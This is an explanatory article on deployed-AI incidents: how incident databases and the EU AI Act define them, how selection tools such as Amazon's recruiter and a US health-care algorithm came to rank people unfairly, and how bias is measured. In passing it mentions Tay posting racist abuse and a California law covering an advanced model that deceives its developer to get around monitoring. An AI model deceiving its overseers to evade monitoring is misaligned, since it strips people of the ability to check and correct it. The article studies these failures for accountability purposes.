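# Documented failures of deployed AI systems: biased rankings, offensive outputs and automated feedback loops

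## What counts as a failure of a deployed AI system?

AI systems sort job applications, answer customers, trade shares and edit web pages, and sometimes they harm people. Researchers and regulators call such an event an AI incident. The term is new, and the organisations that record incidents disagree about what it covers, mostly about borderline cases. Typical incidents are easier to recognise, and three cases illustrate them.

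In the 1980s St George's Hospital Medical School in London chose which applicants to interview using a computer program that marked down women and people whose names looked non-European. In March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Within a day it was posting racist abuse and praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline. On Wikipedia, volunteers run small programs that tidy articles. Researchers who examined ten years of edits found pairs of these programs repeatedly reversing each other's changes, sometimes for years.

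In each of these cases, the program kept running and produced the kind of output its makers had built it to produce, whether a score, a message or an edit.

### From data to a score, a message or an action

Some programs follow rules that a person wrote, such as "restore this link if someone removes it". Others contain a model, a mathematical function whose numbers a computer has set by working through examples, called training data. To build a ranking model, developers might take old applications and the decisions people made on them, and have the computer adjust the numbers until the model's output comes close to those decisions. The model can then score new applications. A score harms applicants only when a school or an employer acts on it, for example by interviewing only the top fifty.

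A chatbot's model does something similar with text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text includes whatever the user has typed and usually a system prompt, the standing instructions that the chatbot's operator places before any user's message. An offensive reply may therefore come from the training data, the operator's instructions or what the user typed, and it can be hard for an outsider to tell which.

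An output becomes an action when software carries it out instead of showing it to a person. A bot is a program that acts automatically on a platform or market, with or without a model. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment system to change things outside the conversation. Programs that act can also get into a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's output changes its own later input, directly or through other systems. The two Wikipedia bots were in such a loop because each corrected edits that broke its rules, which gave the other something to correct.

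A system is deployed once it is used on real people, accounts, markets or records. Developers test systems before deployment, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tests look for anticipated failures under controlled conditions. Real use brings attackers, unplanned uses and behaviour that nobody foresaw. For example, testing a bot alone does not show how it will behave against an opponent. Similarly, testing how closely a ranking tool agrees with past decisions does not show whether those decisions were fair.

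*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) invokes normal accident theory, the view that severe accidents are bound to happen over time in complex systems. That may be true, but how often they happen can still change. Air travel is complex too, and its deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry keeps examining its own accidents. That figure comes from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue that tries to do for AI what accident records did for flying.

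### Four definitions

Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, started the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a news story or other document, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to one already on file. For instance, editors filed two news stories about a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey as two reports of one incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and uses a copy of the database that held 815 incidents and 3,805 reports.

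The current manual for editors, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The harm may affect people, their property or the environment. A system is not implicated if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it, and editors leave such events out of the database.

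The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, defines an AI incident in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) as any "event, circumstance or series of events" in which developing or using an AI system, or a malfunction in one, leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects both. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and the rest. By late 2026 the OECD listed about 18,700 incidents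 and hazards.

A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository (short for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies"), began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* entry in a catalogue of AI tools. Under its definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, an incident is a "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public", amounts to some kind of crisis, loss or disruption, and "causes or potentially causes harm". The repository's scope is broader than this definition suggests, since AIAAIC's submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, also invites cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a public backlash.

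The fourth definition is part of a law. The European Union's AI Act obliges providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report a serious incident, meaning an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
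- serious harm to property or the environment

Oddly, the Act never defines a plain "incident", as the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) acknowledges.

### Where the definitions part

A near miss is an event that almost caused harm but did not. Suppose a robot starts moving dangerously and a worker nearby cuts the power. The AIID counts that as an incident because something outside the system prevented the injury. If the robot had detected its own abnormal movement and shut down, Atherton and McGregor would usually leave the event out because the built-in safeguard worked. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards. AIAAIC counts them as incidents because its definition includes the words "potentially causes", while the AI Act's definition omits them. Sidhu and colleagues note that California's SB 53 covers some cases in which an advanced model deceives its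 developer to get around monitoring, even if no injury follows.

The AIID has a separate category, the "issue", for dangers not tied to a specific event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced it because reports of this sort were piling up in the review queue. One of the paper's examples is the finding that slight changes to a street sign can fool machine learning programs, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited. The OECD's hazard label is broader. The OECD monitor applied it to a news story about United Nations warnings on advanced AI, which involved no specific harm. Comparing the sizes of the two collections therefore shows almost nothing about how much harm AI does.

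In practice, both the AIID and the OECD's monitor hold allegations. The AIID records public allegations, and its editors do not rule on who is right. Its titles include a word such as "allegedly" unless someone has admitted the event or a court or regulator has made a finding. The OECD's wording refers to harm that actually happened, but its monitor relies on press coverage that the OECD does not verify. When articles about one event point to different labels, the monitor uses the most common one.

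The European Commission also requires that the malfunction caused the harm, or is likely to have caused it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote a stricter test for entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID), under which someone must be able to link the harm directly to the AI system's behaviour. According to the AIID, not every entry passes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, treats some uncertainty about cause and extent as unavoidable. Accepting that uncertainty seems right, because a catalogue that waited for proof would hold few cases, many of them added years late. However, it means that an entry shows only that someone made a documented complaint.

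Harm that can't be tied to a specific event is harder to classify. McGregor and colleagues call their own definition "eventy" and describe a case it handles badly. The database had received at least nine reports about Israeli security forces using face recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. None became an incident, because no report identified a Palestinian whom the system had mistaken for someone else. Editors could have counted the system's existence as a privacy violation, but the case might then have failed the requirement that the harm depend on the AI, since the human guards might still do harm without the cameras. If every mistaken identification had been reported, editors would have faced a new incident for each one. To handle such repeats, McGregor and colleagues proposed the "variant", a repeat event with the same system, the same causes and similar harm.

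The OECD's phrase "circumstance or series of events" covers a continuing practice more easily, and Perset and Aranda allow small incidents to add up to a serious one. AIAAIC's word "sudden" fits a continuing practice less well, but its repository also has a category for issues. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that the repository held 411 issues and 1,009 incidents in September 2024.

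All of this affects unfair rankings most. A tool that takes a few points off certain applicants every year causes no single dramatic event, and the people it turns away may never learn their scores. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases built from news tend to over-represent sudden, dramatic events and under-represent slow, diffuse ones. The AIID's current guide partly accommodates slow failures by letting editors date an ongoing episode from the earliest documented discriminatory decision. The European Commission lists a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender among its examples of reportable cases. But it limits the category to infringements that interfere with rights significantly and on a large scale, so a small employer's biased filter might well not qualify.

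### Borderline cases

The table applies the definitions to three invented examples that are somewhat hard to classify. Its entries are interpretations, and only some follow directly from the published rules.

| Example | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers find that a hiring tool is biased and scrap it before any use | Issue at most | Hazard | Possibly, once public | No |
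| A simple script with hand-written rules wrongly cuts people off from a service | Usually an incident | Doubtful | Incident, once public | No |
| A fraudster uses a voice-cloning tool, which works perfectly, to steal money | Incident | Incident | Incident, once public | Unlikely |

Whether the hiring tool counts as a deployed system depends almost entirely on the meaning of "before any use". The AIID's guide normally excludes errors confined to testing. But if recruiters glanced at the scores during a trial, real applicants were at risk, and the tool was deployed whatever the company called it. A project can also do harm before release. Perset and Aranda mention training a model on proprietary information, which could infringe copyright.

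The definitions treat the script differently because they disagree about what AI is. The OECD requires a system that "infers" from its input how to generate an output, which a list of fixed instructions arguably doesn't do. The AI Act's recitals exclude systems that only execute rules people wrote. AIAAIC has "algorithmic" and "automation" in its name, so whether the script is AI hardly matters there.

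The theft committed with the voice-cloning tool is an incident, but it may not be a failure of the software, which did what it was built to do. Atherton and McGregor count such misuse even when the tool works as designed, and the OECD's definition also covers intentional misuse. The AI Act's duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the European Commission would limit it further to intended purposes and reasonably foreseeable misuse. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) observes that the AIID inherited from aviation a focus on avoiding implementation failures, which encourages people to look for technical causes. In this case there may be no technical fault. If anything failed, it was the safeguards around the tool or the decision to release it without them.

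### Old programs, and kinds that overlap

Much of the best evidence about automated harm comes from programs that few people would now call AI. The Wikipedia bots were simple scripts, and the St George's program was written when few offices had a computer. A strict definition could exclude both, but the line is hard to draw. According to the AI Incident Database, computer scientists and philosophers have never settled where algorithms end and intelligence begins, so the database relies on a growing set of editorial rules. Its *About* page lists a trading algorithm that caused a "flash crash" next to a driverless car that killed a pedestrian. *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reported that the database also covers the flight control system that contributed to two deadly crashes of the Boeing 737 Max.

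A simple program can harm a rejected applicant as much as a complex one. Simple programs are also easier to learn from, because an investigator can read the rules and identify the one that caused the harm, which is rarely possible with a model made of billions of numbers. Including them could fill the record with ordinary software bugs, so the AIID's editors leave out routine downtime, everyday inconvenience and events in which AI played no causal part, such as a leak of employee data through conventional access controls at a company that was collecting the data for AI. The old cases help explain how a ranking goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often a 2026 model goes wrong.

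This broad definition covers many kinds of harm, and the opening cases illustrate three. Selection tools, which score, rank or filter people, treat some of them unfairly. Chatbots and image generators produce offensive output, meaning text or images that demean, threaten or sexualise people, or praise atrocities. Automated systems set off chains of actions that nobody intended. A single case can involve two of these kinds of harm. For example, if a hiring tool ranks people unfairly and its developers retrain it each year on the people it helped to hire, it also creates a feedback loop, because this year's scores shape next year's training data. Correcting the scores once would not fix the problem, since the next retraining would still use the skewed records.

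## How does a selection tool come to rank people unfairly?

The builders of a selection tool choose what it should predict, which past cases it should learn from, and which pieces of information about a person, called features, it may use. Any of these choices can put a group of people at a disadvantage, even if the code has no bugs and nobody involved wants to discriminate. Deleting the protected attribute (the trait, such as sex or race, that selectors are legally required to ignore) is rarely enough to prevent this, for reasons that depend on how the unfairness arose.

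### Copying past decisions

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places. It interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants and rejected the rest after reading their forms. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to do this screening, hoping to save work and remove inconsistencies between selectors.

According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), a British Medical Journal editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Franglen analysed how the selectors made their choices, wrote a program that imitated them, and kept modifying it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all of the initial selection. The correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores rose and fell together, not the share of applicants on whom program and panel agreed. They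 could still have disagreed about many people near the cut-off, where small differences decide who gets an interview.

The program penalized ethnic minorities, but the national application form didn't ask about race, so the school deduced it from surname and place of birth. The tuning explains why a penalty like this survives. If a panel tends to mark down applicants with foreign-sounding names, a program that ignores names will disagree with the panel about those applicants, and adding a penalty for such names will raise its correlation with the panel. A programmer who measures success only by agreement with the panel will therefore tend to add the penalty and keep it, because removing it makes the match worse.

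Collier, a senior lecturer at the school who helped to expose the program, described its discovery in a blog post more than thirty years later. In November 1986 Collier passed an office where a junior administrator, William Evans, was processing applications. At Collier's request, Evans entered one applicant as a white man, and the program gave a score of 19, which meant an interview. When Evans entered the same applicant as a non-white woman, the score became 37, which meant rejection. In this account, ethnicity was entered directly on the screen, so a clerk, rather than the program, may have guessed it from the name.

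Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants each year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. That is 3% of applicants, but it equals roughly one in eight of the 500 or so interviews the school held each year. According to Hansard (1988), Parliament's official record, a minister said that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case, *Incident 43*, gives the date as March 1998, ten years after the commission published its report, which could distort counts of incidents by year.

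### Features that stand in for sex

Franglen's program had an explicit entry for sex. A model that reads text can penalise women without such an entry, as Amazon found with an experimental recruiting tool. The main account is *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report that relies on five anonymous people familiar with the project.

Amazon began building software in 2014 to rate job candidates from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from ten years of past résumés, most of which came from men. By 2015 the company had realised that its ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain",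 and graduates of two women's colleges.

The word "women's" was acting as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another. A model can pick up a proxy from records that don't list anyone's sex. Suppose 800 men and 200 women applied in the past, and recruiters hired 10% of the men but only 5% of the women. The word "women's" appears on 40 of the women's résumés and on none of the men's. Recruiters hired two of those 40 applicants, or 5%, and 88 of the other 960, or about 9%. A model that compares hired with rejected applicants will therefore treat the word as a bad sign.

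Amazon edited its programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the models might still sort people in other discriminatory ways. One source said the technology favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Few people would think to remove such words. Men and women probably use many of the 50,000 terms at slightly different rates, and a model can combine many weak clues into a fairly good guess at someone's sex.

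The shortage of women among past applicants, which Dastin blames for the bias, can't be the whole explanation. If Amazon had hired women as often as men with similar résumés, a model comparing hired with rejected applicants would have learned only noise from the word "women's", however few women had applied. So either women had fared worse than similar men in the past, or the models favored résumés that resembled most of those on file and so penalized anything unusual. It's hard to tell which, because Dastin doesn't report exactly what the models predicted.

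It is also unclear how far the tool affected real applicants. According to Dastin's sources, recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on them. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Both accounts can be true if "evaluate" means making a formal assessment. Still, a recruiter who saw a starred list was probably influenced by it, so this seems to have been more than a laboratory test. The ratings also often favoured unqualified people, almost at random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Although the case is good evidence of how proxies arise, it is rather weak evidence of how many women they harmed.

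### Predicting the wrong thing

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used tool. They had access to data that outside researchers rarely get: the tool's inputs, its scores, the quantity its developers had chosen to predict, and records of what later happened to the patients.

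The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of scores qualified automatically for consideration for the programme, and for those above the 55th the hospital asked their doctors to consider it. Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with equal scores. If a score reflects need equally well for both groups, then

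E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

where R is the score, H is a measure of later health and E stands for the average. In words, Black and white patients with the same score should be equally ill on average. They were not. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Measurements of blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia showed the same pattern.

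The developers left race out of the inputs and trained the tool to predict each patient's medical costs over the coming year, on the plausible assumption that sicker people cost more. It predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients received less expensive care than equally ill white patients, costing $1,801 less per year among people with the same number of chronic conditions.

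Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance doesn't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and inflexible jobs, and on mistrust and discrimination in Black patients' dealings with doctors. Whatever the causes, a Black patient generally had to be sicker than a white patient to have the same medical costs and so get the same score.

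To find out how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without race, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
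|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but it made the model worse at finding expensive patients. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice on its face, since the programme exists partly to reduce it. They add that such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so even a hospital that wanted only to save money might do better to predict avoidable costs.

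The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Predicting a mixture of health and cost from the same inputs cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on existing records, and the improvement had yet to reach hospitals when the paper appeared. The paper also reports a rise in the Black share of automatically flagged patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this figure comes from a simulation. In it, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the threshold were equally ill.

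In a lawsuit over layoffs at Meta, the plaintiffs allege that AI tools scored their productivity while they were on protected leave (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). If so, the scores would partly measure who had been away.

### Ranking people by how they will respond

When an employer advertises a job on Facebook, Facebook's software picks which users see the ad, partly by predicting how they will react. The campaign group Global Witness quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the system tries to show people the ads "they will be most interested in".

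Global Witness tested this in 2022 and 2023 by paying to run real job ads in several countries. The ads came from the jobs site Indeed and had gender-neutral pictures and wording, as a lawyer for one of the groups behind a later complaint explained in Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* (2025) reports that men made up 90.9% of the audience for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, while women made up 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher. If women were simply less active on Facebook, or more expensive for advertisers to reach, both audiences should have tilted towards men rather than in opposite directions.

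Some of the tilt may reflect real interests, since more men than women probably want to be mechanics, but ranking can exaggerate a difference. Suppose that 2% of men and 1.5% of women would click on a mechanic's vacancy, and that the platform has equal numbers of men and women and no other information about them. Women are then about 43% of the people who would click. But a system that shows the ad first to the people most likely to click will show it to every man before any woman, and a small advertising budget will run out long before then. Facebook has much more information about each user, so the real sorting is less extreme, but the example shows how a modest gap in interest can become a large gap in who hears about a job. Clicks also feed into later predictions, so showing an ad to a skewed audience can help skew the audience for later ads.

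Regulators have objected to the outcome without needing to show that anyone at Facebook intended it. The US Justice Department sued Facebook over housing ads, alleging discrimination by race, sex and disability. In a 2022 settlement, Facebook agreed to develop a new system to address discrimination in how it delivered those ads.

Global Witness and a Dutch women's rights organisation, Bureau Clara Wichmann, complained about the job ads to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On 18 February 2025 the Institute ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had engaged in indirect discrimination, in which a practice that looks neutral puts people of one sex at a disadvantage. The Institute found that the experiments had created a presumption of discrimination and that Meta had failed to rebut it, according to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited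 indirect gender discrimination*, a summary by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira. The Institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it found.

France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. The watchdog gave Meta three months to report how it would make job ads non-discriminatory. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options.

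### Why deleting the protected attribute is not a cure

Researchers call the deletion strategy "fairness through unawareness". *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) illustrates its weakness with software that advises judges on parole. The developers could remove ethnic origin and keep the number of previous offences, but that number partly reflects how heavily the police have watched different groups. If most of the data are biased in this way, the developers must either discard nearly everything or keep data they know to be biased.

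Deletion would probably have helped most at St George's, where sex and ethnic origin were explicit entries. But the application form had never asked about race, and the school had deduced it anyway. If Franglen had removed those entries and kept tuning the program to match the old gradings, any other detail that correlated with being foreign or female would have improved the match, because the gradings reflected the panel's prejudice. Amazon's 50,000 terms included far more of these substitute details than a person could find and delete.

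The health-care tool already excluded race from its inputs, and its predictions of cost were accurate. Removing more features might have made those predictions less accurate, but the tool would still have predicted cost rather than illness.

Meta already prevented advertisers from targeting Facebook job ads by gender, but the audiences in Global Witness's experiments were still lopsided. That rule restricts advertisers but not the platform's own predictions. Meta acknowledged in the Dutch case that gender data can be part of the algorithm, so it could in principle remove that data. But the system would still learn what interests people from their past clicks, which are also a clue to their gender.

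Deleting the attribute everywhere also makes bias harder to detect. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and white patients only because the hospital had recorded how patients described their own race. For a similar reason, the Commission for Racial Equality recommended adding a question about racial origin to the university application form. Without one, nobody could tell whether a medical school with few minority students was rejecting minority applicants or receiving few applications from them. The people who check a selection tool generally need this information even if the tool can work without it, because most ways of measuring bias in a ranking depend on it.

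How to fix an unfair tool depends on what made it unfair. In the health-care test, changing the target but keeping the same features removed most of the measured disparity. If a tool copies past decisions, developers would need to train it on something better than those decisions, which can be hard to find. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hiring algorithms often predict supervisors' ratings of employees, which have their own racial and gender biases.

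### Does the tool only reflect human bias?

The *British Medical Journal* editorial argued that the program at St George's was not adding bias but "merely reflecting that already in the system". There is much truth in this. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, a study of 6,901 applicants to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990, found discrimination even after St George's had changed its procedures. Allowing for qualifications and some other differences, applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to the names.

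St George's may have been fairer than its neighbours. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, although student figures are weak evidence of fairness without figures for applicants. Giving the forms back to a panel would not have guaranteed fair treatment.

Human review did not correct the health-care tool's bias either. Doctors could use their own judgement about which high-scoring patients to enrol, and 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

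The defence is much weaker for the health-care tool, though. No panel of doctors had decided that Black patients needed the programme less. The tool turned an existing inequality in spending into an inequality in access to extra help, which is a new harm.

Automation can also spread a bias further. A prejudiced doctor affects his or her own patients, whereas health-care organisations apply tools of this type to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates cited by Obermeyer and colleagues. Predicting cost was the industry's standard approach, so one questionable choice could affect patients in many places.

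Franglen wanted to make selection consistent, but consistency also made unfair penalties harder to avoid. Human selectors differ, so an applicant whom one would mark down for a foreign name might be assessed by another who wouldn't. The program applied its penalties to everybody. It also preserved the habits of a 1970s panel until 1986, even if selectors by then would have chosen differently. If many employers buy the same hiring tool, an applicant may face the same penalty at each of them.

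A score on a form also doesn't show how it was produced. Many of the staff at St George's had no idea what was in the program, and the editorial criticised those who did know for failing to report the bias. Collier had noticed handwritten scores on application forms and sent the dean four letters asking how the school selected its students. The dean replied, in a corridor, that Collier would not understand the program. Evans had raised concerns internally in 1984, and according to a confidential memo that Collier quotes, a manager answered that such matters "should be kept confidential". Applicants knew even less, and the same can be true of people assessed by modern hiring software. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Dastin that such software is hard to challenge in court because candidates may never know that an employer used it.

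Yet the program also made the discrimination at St George's unusually easy to demonstrate. Evans changed two entries, and the score went from 19 to 37. Nobody can rerun a meeting of human selectors with only an applicant's sex and ethnicity changed. The test took a few moments, but it required access to the program and a willing administrator, and companies that sell selection tools seldom give outsiders such access.

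## How is bias in a ranking measured and proved?

People who cannot inspect how a selection tool works can still study its results. They can count how many applicants from each group pass, or submit pairs of applications that differ only in a name or date of birth. Counting can cover millions of real applicants, but it doesn't show what caused a gap. Matched pairs come much closer to isolating a cause, though the applicants are usually fictitious. Rejected applicants rarely have evidence of either a gap or its cause, and a court may want both.

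### Counting who gets through

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom a tool passes on to the next stage. US regulators compare these rates using the four-fifths rule, which dates from federal guidelines of 1978. They divide a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A result below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group, whether or not it was meant to.

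Take an invented example. A tool advances 60 of 200 younger applicants, or 30%, and 27 of 150 older ones, or 18%. The ratio is 0.18/0.30 = 0.60, well below the line. (The 1978 guidelines cover race, sex, religion and national origin rather than age, but the arithmetic is the same for any two groups.)

A small group can fall below 0.8 through bad luck, so investigators also check whether chance could explain the gap. The usual test is

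z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for everyone together. Here p is 87/350, or 0.249, and z comes to about 2.6. By convention, anything from 1.96 upwards counts as statistically significant. If both groups really had the same chance, a gap this large would turn up about once in a hundred times. Had the tool advanced 15 of 50 younger applicants and 9 of 50 older ones, the ratio would still be 0.60, but z would be only 1.4 and luck would be a reasonable explanation.

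So the invented tool very probably favours younger applicants in its results. We can't tell why from the figures. It may mark down people who graduated long ago, or the older applicants may have had less of the experience the job required. US law also lets an employer defend a gap like this, for instance by showing that the test measures something the job requires.

When a tool passes nearly everyone, the ratio of two groups' pass rates can be close to 1 even if their rejection rates differ widely. If the tool advances 96% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.94, but it rejects the second group two and a half times as often.

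Pooling many jobs can also hide a gap, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company that assessed job applicants through online games. The records covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. It also tried to remove bias from every model.

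Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. When the researchers examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and about 26% of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and about 15%. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most favoured group in those positions, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains the discrepancy with an imagined tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so that its average across the two can look fair.

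Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms, so Bommasani and colleagues used a stricter threshold to limit them. Without it, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would have been 17.6%. About 60% of applicants didn't state their race, which leaves a large gap in the data. Even so, the case for counting position by position seems strong, since a person applies for a particular job rather than an average of all 1,746. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, but its guidance describes an audit that uses a vendor's data from several employers and does not address the difference between results for individual positions and results averaged across them.

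The records also made it possible to measure repeated rejection, regardless of race. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the four decisions had been independent, the share would have been about 3% (0.418⁴). One reason for the difference is that pymetrics stored game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so one poor session could hurt an applicant's chances with several employers.

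Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, and they suggest that reliance on a single vendor explains the difference. The comparison is weaker than it looks because those researchers made their invented applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and some would probably do badly with many employers even if each employer used its own test.

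### How ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right

Selection rates don't measure whether the decisions were correct. To count mistakes, a researcher has to know what happened to people afterwards. The best-known dispute about such mistakes concerns COMPAS, a program used in criminal courts that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and published the results in *Machine Bias* (2016). They treated scores of 5 or more as "higher risk" and checked who faced a new charge within two years.

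| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of all defendants who reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders scored higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Miss rate: share of reoffenders scored lower risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Precision: share of those scored higher risk who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

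ProPublica pointed to the middle two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score, and white reoffenders were far more likely than black ones to have a lower-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, 2016) that the last row was the one that mattered. A judge who sees a higher-risk score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was about the same for both groups. Calibration is a stricter version of this idea, which requires that equal shares of each group reoffend at every score. Obermeyer and colleagues ran this kind of test when they compared patients with equal scores.

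The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), explained the conflict with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) of a program that predicts reoffending follows from the base rate p, the precision PPV and the miss rate FNR. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

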